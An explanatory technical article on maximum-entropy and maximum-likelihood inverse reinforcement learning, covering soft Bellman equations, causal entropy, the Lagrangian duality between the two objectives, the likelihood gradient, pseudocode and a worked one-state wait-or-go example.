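# Maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning: how the two-level fit works, what it assumes, and where it fails

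## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function that accounts for an agent's recorded behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent can take in each situation, and so represents what the agent wants. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an engineer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The inverse problem arises when good behaviour is easier to record than to specify. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer with logs of expert helicopter pilots.

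Maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood IRL both assume that the demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour was recorded (called the "expert" in many papers), acts partly at random but favours better actions. Both methods adjust the reward until this model of the demonstrator predicts the recorded actions as well as it can. Predicting actions from a reward requires working out how an agent with that reward would behave. This is a full reinforcement-learning problem, and the method must solve it again after each adjustment.

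### Decision processes, policies and demonstrations

Most work on IRL describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) writes an MDP as a list of six items, (S, A, P, η, r, γ). S is the set of states, or situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions open to it. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and η gives the probability of starting in each state. The reward for taking action a in state s is r(s, a), which is the item missing in an IRL problem. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for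 about 35 per cent of its full value.

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions. The agent can go, which earns a reward θ and ends the episode, or wait, which earns 0 and leaves the agent in the same state. The single number θ describes all of the agent's aims.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on; in the wait-or-go example a typical one is "wait, wait, go". For many purposes the order of events matters less than how much time the policy spends where, and the occupancy of a policy measures that:

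d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The occupancy d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, scaled by 1 − γ so that the shares add up to one. The policy's expected discounted reward is the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same amount in expectation under every possible reward function.

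Demonstration datasets come in slightly different formats. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) allows either whole trajectories, each with a context such as a task description, or separate state-action pairs. Kang uses triples (s, a, s′) of state, action and next state. None of these formats includes the reward.

Much of the statistical theory also assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every data point comes from the same probability distribution and that knowing one gives no information about the others. Repeated tosses of a coin satisfy both conditions. Kang applies this assumption to single transitions, treating each triple as a fresh draw from the demonstrator's occupancy. But consecutive steps of one trajectory are dependent, because a car's position now largely determines its position a second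 later. Liu and Zhu (2024) identify this dependence as the main difficulty in their analysis in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Whole trajectories can still be i.i.d. if the same demonstrator starts each one afresh, even though the steps within them are not.

### Why a reward and not a copy of the behaviour

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to use demonstrations. It trains a model by supervised learning to output the demonstrator's action in each state, and it needs no reward. Gammelli and colleagues explain that its small errors accumulate: a slightly wrong action takes the learner to a slightly unfamiliar state, where its next action is worse, until it reaches states the data do not cover. They compare cloning with inferring a reward, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may reproduce a right turn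 at a particular junction but give no useful guidance at a junction the expert never passed. A robot that has instead learned to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

The deeper reason for inferring the reward is to predict what an agent will do when circumstances change. A policy depends on both what the agent wants and how its surroundings respond, and copying the policy does not separate the two. If a road closes, the copied policy will still turn into it. With the reward, one can use the new transition probabilities to compute what the agent would do now. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this idea to a founding presupposition of reinforcement learning, that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".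 Zeng and colleagues call such predictions counterfactual analysis and present them as the main reason to estimate rewards accurately.

They also tested the idea on simulated walking robots. From a single demonstrated trajectory of one robot, Custom-Ant, they inferred a reward that depended only on the state, then used it to train a new policy for Disabled-Ant, which has different dynamics. The policy scored 188, against 320 for one trained on the true reward and about −1 for one trained on a reward from IQ-Learn, a competing method that recovers the reward only indirectly. So the inferred reward carried over, but only partly. Refitting it on Disabled-Ant with the original demonstration data raised the score to 222. Behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions, did badly even without a change of robot. On the standard Ant task, again with one demonstrated trajectory, it scored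 760, against 4,984 for the maximum-likelihood method and 5,926 for the demonstrator. This comparison slightly favours IRL, because behaviour cloning had only the recording to learn from, while the maximum-likelihood method could also practise in the simulator.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), whose own theorem describes this ambiguity exactly for entropy-regularised problems, credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then characterised the large set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To choose from the set, they proposed heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much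 as possible. Abbeel and Ng instead aimed to find a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator's. They took the reward to be a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. In their main example, highway driving, the features included whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations are its expected discounted totals of each feature. If these lie within ε of the demonstrator's, and the true weight vector has length at most 1, the policy's expected reward is within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever the true weights are. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and repeats until no weights give a margin above ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a bounded number of rounds, and stated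 that it need not recover the true reward.

### Entropy and the soft-optimal policy

Optimality, taken literally, is an awkward model of recorded behaviour. An optimal policy gives probability zero to every inferior action, so one slip in a thousand recorded steps would be enough to rule out the demonstrator's true reward. The maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood methods make room for slips by changing what the demonstrator maximises. They add to the reward in each state the entropy of the policy there,

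H(π(· | s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

which measures how spread out the choice is. With two actions it is 0 when the agent always takes the same one and log 2, about 0.69, when it takes each half the time. The policy that maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ))] is the soft-optimal policy. It gives up some reward to keep its options spread, and it gives up least where the stakes are high.

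Two linked quantities describe it. The soft Q-value Q(s, a) is the worth of taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally from then on, and the soft value V(s) is the worth of being in s before choosing:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

The first line adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states the action may lead to. Substituting the second line into the first gives the soft Bellman equation, which defines Q in terms of itself one step later. The third line turns Q-values into choice probabilities, so an action whose Q-value is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

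The logarithm of a sum of exponentials comes from the entropy term. At a single state, the agent chooses probabilities q(a) that sum to one and maximise Σₐ q(a) Q(s, a) − Σₐ q(a) log q(a). Setting the derivative to zero, with the constraint included, gives log q(a) = Q(s, a) minus a constant that is the same for all actions, so q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s, a). With these probabilities, the objective equals log Σₐ exp Q(s, a). Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the maximum, maxₐ Q(s, a), instead. The logarithm is at least as large as the maximum and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The difference is close to zero when one action is far better than the rest and greatest when all are equally good.

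In the wait-or-go example, take θ = 1 and γ = 0.9. An ordinary optimal agent goes at once, because the same reward one step later is worth only 0.9. For the soft-optimal agent, Q(go) = 1 and Q(wait) = 0.9V, so V = log(exp 1 + exp 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 2.51. At each step, the agent goes with probability 0.22 and waits with probability 0.78. Its expected discounted reward falls from 1 to 0.74, but it gains about 1.77 in discounted entropy because waiting lets it choose at random again. It would go half the time if θ were about 6.24. The size of an inferred reward is therefore meaningful only relative to the weight on entropy, which is 1 in these formulas. Doubling both the weight and the reward does not change the policy.

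The model does not strictly require the demonstrator to have a taste for randomness, and a real one may not. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice (Kang cites Rust's 1987 work) assume that the agent always takes the best action, but that each action's payoff includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. Under this assumption, the agent who waits is waiting for a better shock. Kang proves that when the shocks are independent, average zero and follow a Gumbel distribution with unit scale, which is a lopsided bell curve, the two models have the same Q-values and choice probabilities, so an observer cannot distinguish them from any number of recorded states and actions.

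Kang also shows that applying the soft Bellman equation once to any two candidate Q-functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so each reward has exactly one solution Q and one soft-optimal policy. The recorded actions therefore have a well-defined likelihood under each reward, which an algorithm can try to increase. However, a policy does not determine a unique reward.

### Two meanings of "offline"

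Papers on IRL use "offline" in two senses, and the same algorithm can be offline in one and online in the other. In the first sense, all the demonstrations are available before fitting starts, so the learner's objective never changes. Liu and Zhu use the word this way. Their own method updates the reward after each new step of an unfinished trajectory, and each step adds a term to the loss. In one of their examples, rescuers must infer a gunman's intentions while he is still moving. By comparison, ML-IRL, the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, "only solves an offline optimization problem".

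The second sense comes from reinforcement learning and concerns what the learner may do. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), a paper on training language models from demonstrations, defines offline reinforcement learning as learning from a fixed dataset of logged decisions, without interacting with the environment. The learner cannot try an action to see what follows, so it has no direct evidence about actions that do not appear in the log.

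ML-IRL has a fixed objective but needs new data throughout training. In every round, it runs its current policy in the environment or a simulator and compares the resulting trajectory with a demonstrated one. Zeng and colleagues name "the requirement for online training" as a limitation. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), which extends the maximum-likelihood approach to a fixed dataset, therefore classes the earlier method as online IRL.

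Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) use a footnote in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* to clarify that their setting is "online" only in that the learner explores to estimate the transition probabilities, and that the demonstrations are a batch collected beforehand. They defend this combination on the grounds that most real applications have existing recordings and an agent that is free to explore. In medical treatment, the agent is not free to explore, because nobody may try out treatments on patients merely to see what happens. The learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from the existing records.

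## Two objectives and when they are the same

Maximum-entropy IRL began as a model of whole paths. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers, and like Abbeel and Ng they looked for behaviour whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's. Many different distributions over routes pass that test. To choose among them they used the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that meets the constraints and is otherwise as spread out as possible. For deterministic transitions, where each action has one certain outcome, the result is

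P(path) = exp R(path) / Z.

R(path) is the total reward along the path, a weighted sum of the path's features. Z is the sum of exp R over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

### Why the path formula is exact for certain outcomes

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a soft-optimal agent produces exactly these probabilities when transitions are deterministic. The log-probability of each choice is Q(s, a) − V(s). Without discounting, if action a leads for certain to s′, then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). Summing the log-probabilities along a path cancels each V(s′) against the −V of the next step and leaves the total reward minus V(s₀), so Z is exp V(s₀).

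The wait-or-go example confirms this. Suppose the episode lasts at most three steps, with θ = 1 and no discounting. The agent can go at the first, second or third step for a reward of 1, or wait all three times for a reward of 0. Z is then 3e + 1 ≈ 9.15, so each path that ends in going has probability 0.30 and the path with three waits has probability 0.11. Working backwards with the soft Bellman equation gives values of 1.31 at the third step, 1.86 at the second and 2.21 at the first, which equals log Z.

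Using ordinary values instead of soft ones would give a different answer. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first road. Their formula gives each route a third of the traffic. An older model chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its ordinary optimal value. It splits the traffic evenly at A, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. A soft-optimal agent gives each route a third because the soft value at the end of the shared road is log 2 higher than the ordinary value, since two equally good routes continue from there.

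Their Pittsburgh road network had over 300,000 segments, and its turns were deterministic, so the formula was exact. They fitted the weights of 22 road features to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers and tested the model on 7,403 withheld trips. The model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 75.3 per cent for a margin-based method and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route.

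### What goes wrong when outcomes are random

For random transitions, the 2008 paper weights each path by the exponential of its reward multiplied by the probability of each transition along it. A small lottery shows the problem. An agent can take a safe payment of 2, or gamble for a payment of 6 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's average payoff is 0.6. The formula gives the safe path a weight of e² ≈ 7.4, the winning gamble 0.1 × e⁶ ≈ 40.3 and the losing gamble 0.9. The agent therefore gambles 85 per cent of the time. The formula also implies that it wins 98 per cent of its gambles, although the true probability of winning is only 10 per cent.

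Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, identifies the cause. The formula in effect lets the agent choose the outcomes as well as its actions, subject to a penalty for departing from the true odds. In the lottery, raising the chance of winning from 10 to 98 per cent lifts the average payoff to 5.87, and the penalty is 2.15, so the gamble counts as worth 3.72. In general the formula values an action by

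r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′) | s, a],

where the soft Bellman equation has r(s, a) + E[V(s′) | s, a]. (The discount is left out.) The first is never smaller than the second. They agree when every possible next state has the same value, and for small differences the excess is about half the variance of V(s′). The error is thus always towards optimism, and it is largest where an action has a rare and very good outcome.

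In IRL, this error distorts the fitted reward. Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal and gambles 20 per cent of the time, and the analyst knows the lottery's payoffs but not the value of the safe option. Maximum likelihood under the path formula estimates that value at 5.12, when it is really 2. Because the formula overvalues the gamble, it must also overvalue the safe option to explain why the demonstrator usually chooses it.

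Ziebart and colleagues presented the formula as an approximation. The full computation draws the outcome of every action in every state in advance, applies the deterministic formula to the resulting world, and averages over draws. They called this generally intractable, so they simplified it by assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every draw. The second assumption fails in the lottery, where Z is 411 if the ticket wins and 8.4 if it loses. Even without these assumptions, the average is wrong because it describes an agent who knows the draw before choosing. That agent gambles a plausible 21 per cent of the time but wins 48 per cent of its gambles.

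### Causal entropy

The repair came two years later. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, pointed out that an agent does not know future states when it acts, so a model of its choices should not condition on them. They replaced the entropy of the path with its causal entropy. For a Markov policy, with discounting included, this is

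H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

Causal entropy adds up the agent's uncertainty about each action, given what the agent has seen by then, and leaves out the uncertainty in the environment's responses. A soft-optimal agent receives this same sum of entropies on top of its reward.

Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a path is the sum of the causal entropy and the entropy of the transitions. Maximising this sum would favour actions just because their results are hard to predict, even when the transition probabilities are fixed at their true values. In the lottery, this adds a bonus of 0.33 for gambling. Maximising only the causal entropy removes the bonus. The solution is then given by the soft Bellman equation, with the average outside the logarithm, and the gamble is worth 0.6.

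| Model of the agent in the lottery | Gambles | Wins, among gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 path formula | 85% | 98% |
| 2008 average over draws, before simplifying | 21% | 48% |
| Path entropy with the true odds | 25% | 10% |
| Causal entropy | 20% | 10% |

Levine derives the last row differently, by looking for the distribution closest to the 2008 path distribution when the agent can change its policy but not the transition probabilities.

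The 2010 paper also gives a reason to prefer maximum causal entropy that does not depend on demonstrators liking randomness. Suppose a forecaster must predict a demonstrator's actions one at a time, and an adversary may pick any demonstrator whose feature expectations equal the observed ones. The forecaster's log-loss is minus the log-probability it gave to the action taken. The maximum-causal-entropy policy has the smallest worst-case expected log-loss of all possible forecasts. The 2008 treatment of random transitions has no such guarantee.

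Papers published in 2026 still state the 2008 formula. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses it on a deterministic grid, where it is exact. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) writes it without a transition term, then runs experiments on a grid where 30 per cent of moves are random. The textbook by Gammelli and colleagues also presents the exponential form. The fit can still be correct when the printed formula is wrong, because the gradient used in training depends on how often the model's policy visits each state. If the code computes that policy with the soft Bellman equation, it fits the causal model, whichever likelihood the paper prints.

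### The two problems

With causal entropy in place, the two objectives can be written side by side. Let φ(s, a) be the vector of features and F(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] the feature expectations of policy π. Write π_E for the demonstrator's policy. MaxEnt-IRL is a search over policies:

maximise H(π) over π, subject to F(π) = F(π_E).

No reward appears in it. ML-IRL is a search over reward parameters θ:

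maximise L(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)] over θ, with the average taken over the demonstrator's trajectories,

subject to π_θ being the soft-optimal policy for the reward r(s, a; θ).

Zeng and colleagues call the first line of ML-IRL the upper level and the constraint the lower level. L omits the probabilities of the recorded transitions because they do not depend on θ. The factor γᵗ makes L a discounted log-likelihood, in which later actions count less. Gleave and Toyer observe that the exponential of L is not a proper probability distribution when γ is below 1. They keep the factor because the link to MaxEnt-IRL depends on it.

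### Why they are the same for a linear reward

Zeng and colleagues prove that if the reward is linear, r(s, a; θ) = θ·φ(s, a), ML-IRL is the Lagrangian dual of MaxEnt-IRL and the two have matching optimal values. They present this as new for the infinite-horizon discounted problem; similar results for finite horizons came earlier. The argument starts by replacing the matching constraint with a price on violating it:

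Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ·(F(π) − F(π_E)).

The vector θ holds one multiplier per feature. For fixed θ, the policy affects only H(π) + θ·F(π), and θ·F(π) is the expected discounted total of θ·φ(s, a). So the best policy for fixed multipliers is the soft-optimal policy π_θ for a reward whose weights are those multipliers. This is where a reward enters a problem that began without one. The value it achieves is the average soft value of the starting state, which gives the dual function

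g(θ) = E[V_θ(s₀)] − θ·F(π_E).

Now take the likelihood. Each log π_θ(a | s) equals Q_θ(s, a) − V_θ(s), or θ·φ(s, a) + γ E[V_θ(s′) | s, a] − V_θ(s). Summed along the demonstrator's trajectories with weights γᵗ, the soft values cancel in pairs as they did for deterministic paths, this time on average. What is left is

L(θ) = θ·F(π_E) − E[V_θ(s₀)],

which is −g(θ). Minimising the dual and maximising the likelihood are therefore the same problem.

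For any fixed policy π, H(π) + θ·F(π) is linear in θ. E[V_θ(s₀)] is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex. L is a linear function of θ minus E[V_θ(s₀)], so it is concave, and any point where its gradient is zero is a global maximum.

It remains to show that the optimal values agree. Any policy that meets the matching constraint has Λ(π, θ) = H(π), and so its entropy cannot exceed g(θ) for any θ. At the minimum of g the gradient is zero, and the gradient (derived in the next section) is F(π_θ) − F(π_E). The policy π_θ then meets the constraint itself, and its entropy equals g(θ), so no other matching policy can have more. At the optimum,

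H(π\*) = −L(θ\*).

Zeng and colleagues state the equality without the minus sign, but the two expressions at the end of their proof are negatives of each other, and a log-likelihood of discrete actions cannot be positive. The equality means that, under the fitted model, the demonstrator's actions have the same average log-probability as actions drawn from the model itself.

In the wait-or-go example, the single feature is 1 for going and 0 for waiting. A demonstrator who goes half the time has a feature expectation of 0.909 at γ = 0.9. The likelihood is L(θ) = 0.909θ − V(θ), which is −1.60 at θ = 1 and reaches its maximum of −1.26 at θ ≈ 6.24. That maximum is the negative of the discounted entropy of going half the time, which is 1.26. The inferred reward weight is also the constraint's multiplier, so it is the rate at which the largest achievable entropy falls as the required feature expectation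 rises. Here, if the constraint required a slightly higher feature expectation, so that the agent had to go sooner, that entropy would fall by 6.24 per unit of increase.

Three conditions sit under this result, and each has practical consequences.

The optimum has to exist, and it doesn't if the demonstrator always goes at once. In that case L rises towards zero as θ grows but never reaches a maximum, because a soft-optimal agent would always go at once only if the reward were infinite. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey exclude such cases by requiring that the constraints be achievable and that the distribution give some probability to every action. They also mention relaxing the constraints to hold within a small margin, which keeps the weights finite.

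Whether the MaxEnt-IRL problem is convex depends on the choice of variables. Gleave and Toyer warn that it is not convex in general, whereas the 2010 paper calls it convex, and both are correct. The probability of a path contains the product of the policy's action probabilities at successive steps, so the feature constraints are not linear in those individual probabilities. The 2010 proof takes the whole product as the variable, which makes the constraints linear.

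Finally, the cancellation holds for averages over the demonstrator's true distribution. Gleave and Toyer point out that with a finite set of recordings in a random environment, the next states in the data will not match the transition probabilities exactly. For example, a demonstrator might win three of ten gambles when the odds predict fewer wins, so its recorded features are better than its choices would produce on average. Matching those features then gives slightly different weights from maximising the likelihood of the actions, and the difference shrinks toward zero as the data grow.

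### What a neural-network reward gives up

Zeng and colleagues designed ML-IRL to allow rewards that are not linear in θ, such as the output of a neural network. The likelihood remains well defined, because every reward still has exactly one soft-optimal policy. But the parameters are no longer multipliers of any fixed set of constraints. Gleave and Toyer say the maximum-entropy justification then no longer holds, though the method "does still appear to work well in practice".

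A weaker kind of matching still holds where the gradient of L is zero. There, the fitted policy and the demonstrator have the same expected discounted total of ∇r(s, a; θ), the derivative of the reward with respect to its parameters. These derivatives act as features, but they depend on the fitted θ instead of being chosen beforehand. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that a policy with matching features gets as much reward as the demonstrator carries over only if the true reward is a weighted sum of these derivatives.

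A reward that is nonlinear in θ can also make the likelihood non-concave. For the demonstrator who goes half the time, writing the reward for going as θ² instead of θ gives the likelihood two maxima, at θ ≈ 2.50 and θ ≈ −2.50, with a minimum between them at zero. The gradient is zero at that minimum, so gradient ascent started there would never move and would return a reward of 0 instead of the correct 6.24. These two maxima describe the same reward, so either will do, but a large network may also have maxima that describe different rewards, some with lower likelihoods. For nonlinear rewards, Zeng and colleagues therefore prove convergence to a point where the gradient is zero, but do not claim that it is the best one.

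The difficulty comes entirely from the parameterisation. The log-likelihood is concave in the reward when the reward is a table with one number for each state-action pair. Such a table is a linear reward with one feature per pair, so matching its features means matching the demonstrator's occupancy everywhere. But with a table, the data provide no information about pairs that never occur in them, and people usually use a neural network to generalise to those pairs.

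### The same model in economics

Economists' dynamic discrete choice models, which have private shocks in place of the entropy bonus, lead to the same likelihood. The agent picks the action a with the largest Q(s, a) + εₐ, where εₐ is the shock to that action. Kang's proof that the two models coincide uses the fact that the largest of several independent unit-scale Gumbel shocks also has a Gumbel distribution. A unit-scale Gumbel shock with location ν is below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − ν))). The largest shock is below x only if all of them are, so we multiply these probabilities. The exponents add up, and the product is a Gumbel distribution with location log Σₐ exp νₐ.

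So when the shocks have mean zero, the expected value of the best available option is log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), which is the soft value V(s). A similar calculation shows that action a is the best option with the soft-optimal probability π(a | s). Rust's algorithm for estimating discrete choice models, described in the next section, therefore has the same nested structure as ML-IRL.

The entropy bonus also has a counterpart in the model with shocks, which is the agent's gain from being able to choose when to take each action. Shocks average zero over all actions, but the agent tends to choose an action when its shock is high. Kang shows that the average shock attached to a chosen action is −log π(a | s). In the wait-or-go example with θ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the shock to going averages 1.51 when the agent goes, and the shock to waiting averages 0.25 when it waits. Weighted by how often the agent takes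 each action, the average is 0.53 per step, which equals the entropy of the policy.

Recorded states and actions cannot distinguish the two models, because the probability of a trajectory depends only on the starting distribution, the transition probabilities and the policy, and for any given reward these are the same in both. An analyst would need other evidence, such as a record of the shocks.

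The Q-values of the two models are equal only if the shocks average zero. Kang notes that a nonzero average shifts every Q-value by the same constant and leaves the policy unchanged. This is true when the process never ends. In the wait-or-go example, the policy would change because only an agent who waits receives another shock, so a positive average would make waiting more attractive.

The two accounts predict the same actions, but the choice between them matters to anyone who wants to use the inferred reward to advise or overrule the demonstrator. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy term as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes. On that reading, an agent who is made to go at once is better off, because its expected discounted reward rises from 0.74 to 1. On the economists' reading, the agent is worse off, because its expected value falls to 1 from 2.51, which includes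 the shocks it would have waited for.

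## The nested computation, step by step

MaxEnt-IRL and ML-IRL lead to the same computation when the reward is linear, and the ML-IRL version also works unchanged for nonlinear rewards. The algorithm starts from arbitrary reward parameters θ and repeats four steps. First, it computes the reward r(s, a; θ) of every state-action pair. Second, it solves the soft Bellman equation for that reward to get the policy π_θ. Third, it calculates the rewards π_θ would collect and how those rewards depend on θ. Fourth, it adjusts θ so that the next policy behaves more like the demonstrator. The loop may run for hundreds of rounds.

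### The gradient

The upper level needs the derivative of the log-likelihood L(θ) with respect to the reward parameters. The soft values cancel along the demonstrator's trajectories for any reward, linear or not, which leaves

L(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] − E[V_θ(s₀)],

where the first average is over the demonstrator's trajectories and the second is over starting states. The first term is easy to differentiate, because the demonstrator's behaviour does not depend on θ. The second requires the derivative of the soft value. Differentiating V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a), and then the equation for Q, gives

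∇V(s) = Σₐ π_θ(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)

∇Q(s, a) = ∇r(s, a; θ) + γ E[∇V(s′) | s, a].

For a linear reward, ∇r is the feature vector φ(s, a). The two lines together form an ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy, with ∇r in place of the reward and no entropy term. Substituting each line into the other repeatedly turns ∇V(s₀) into the discounted total of ∇r that the policy expects to accumulate. Write G(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)] for this total under a policy π. Then

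∇L(θ) = G(π_E) − G(π_θ).

Zeng and colleagues derive this formula for the infinite-horizon problem, and Gleave and Toyer derive it for a finite horizon. One intermediate line of the proof by Zeng and colleagues drops the factor γᵗ, but the result is correct. In terms of occupancies, the gradient is the sum over all state-action pairs of [d_E(s, a) − d_θ(s, a)] ∇r(s, a; θ), divided by 1 − γ. The update therefore raises the reward where the demonstrator spends more time than the current policy and lowers it where the demonstrator spends less.

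### Why the solver need not be differentiated

The formula contains no derivative of the policy, even though changing θ changes the policy. This is because L depends on the policy only through V_θ(s₀), the highest value any policy can achieve, and at a maximum, a small change of policy has no first-order effect on the value. Economists call this the envelope theorem, and *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) uses it for the same derivative. In the wait-or-go example at θ = 0 and γ = 0.9, raising θ to 0.1 increases the agent's value by 0.0664 if the agent keeps its old policy. Switching to the new soft-optimal policy adds only 0.0004 more.

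Most two-level problems have no such shortcut. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the general gradient, which accounts for how the lower-level solution changes with the upper-level parameters. This gradient requires the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the lower-level loss. For a policy network with 10,000 parameters, that matrix has 100 million entries.

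In the wait-or-go example, the long route multiplies only two rates. Suppose the demonstrator goes with probability 0.8. At θ = 0, the policy's probability of going increases at a rate of 0.0554 per unit of θ, and the log-likelihood increases at a rate of 5.62 per unit of that probability. The product is 0.312, and the difference of averages gives the same value.

Sevriukov and colleagues prove that if the lower level is solved exactly and the policy class can represent the solution, the large matrix is proportional to the policy's Fisher information, which they can estimate from sampled actions. But under those conditions the simple formula gives the same gradient, so the longer calculation can make a difference only when the policy is approximate. They compared a compressed version of their method with the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, which uses the simple formula, giving each 24 hours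 of computing. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, policies trained on either reward earned the maximum score of 500, but the Fisher method predicted the demonstrator's actions better, with a negative log-likelihood of 183 against 331. On a linear control task, the simple formula predicted them slightly better, at 248 against 252, and its policy also earned more reward. Because the results on these two small tasks point in opposite directions, they give little reason to prefer the longer calculation.

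### Pseudocode and cost

For a table of states and actions with known transition probabilities, the whole method is short:

```
choose θ; set V(s) = 0 for every state
repeat
    # lower level: solve the soft Bellman equation
    repeat
        Q(s,a) = r(s,a;θ) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s')
        V_new(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)
        change = max_s |V_new(s) - V(s)|
        V = V_new
    until change is below the tolerance
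    π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))

    # run the policy forward from the starting states
    μ(s) = η(s);  m(s,a) = 0
    repeat
        m(s,a) = m(s,a) + μ(s) π(a|s)
        μ(s') = γ Σ_{s,a} μ(s) π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)
    until the sum of μ is below the tolerance

    # upper level: compare with the demonstrator and move θ
    G_policy = Σ_{s,a} m(s,a) ∇r(s,a;θ)
    G_demo   = mean over demonstrations of Σ_t γ^t ∇r(s_t,a_t;θ)
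    θ = θ + α (G_demo - G_policy)
until G_demo - G_policy is close to zero
```

The array m holds the policy's occupancy divided by 1 − γ, and α is the step size. With a linear reward, G_demo does not change between rounds, so the program can compute it once. In double precision, exp overflows for inputs above about 709, and soft values can be larger than that. A practical version therefore subtracts the largest Q-value before taking exponentials and adds it back afterwards.

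The two inner loops take up most of the computation. Kang describes the computation for one sweep of soft value iteration as proportional to |S| × |A|, the number of state-action pairs, which treats the average over next states as a single operation. If each action can lead to b different states, a sweep takes about |S| × |A| × b multiplications, and b can be as large as |S|.

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so reaching an error of ε takes roughly log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) sweeps. To guarantee a millionfold reduction in the initial error takes 132 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 1,375 at γ = 0.99 and about 13,800 at γ = 0.999. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 5 possible next states per action and γ = 0.99, the lower level takes about 28 million multiplications per round. The forward pass takes about the same number, because the mass in μ also shrinks by a factor of γ at each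 step. A modern computer does this in a fraction of a second, but the work grows with the number of states and must be repeated in every round.

Starting each round from the previous round's V, as the pseudocode does, saves some sweeps. Zeng and colleagues show that a change in θ of length δ moves every soft Q-value by at most L δ/(1 − γ), where L is the largest possible length of ∇r. A small step in θ therefore leaves the old values close to the new solution. Updating the policy and reward in a single loop relies on the same fact.

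### The wait-or-go example in full

In the wait-or-go example, the answer can be worked out by hand and compared with what the algorithm does. Suppose the demonstrator goes with probability p at each step. The soft-optimal policy waits with probability exp(γV − V), and setting this equal to 1 − p gives

V = −ln(1 − p)/(1 − γ).

It goes with probability exp(θ − V), and setting this equal to p gives

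θ = V + ln p.

With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, V ≈ 16.09 and θ ≈ 15.87.

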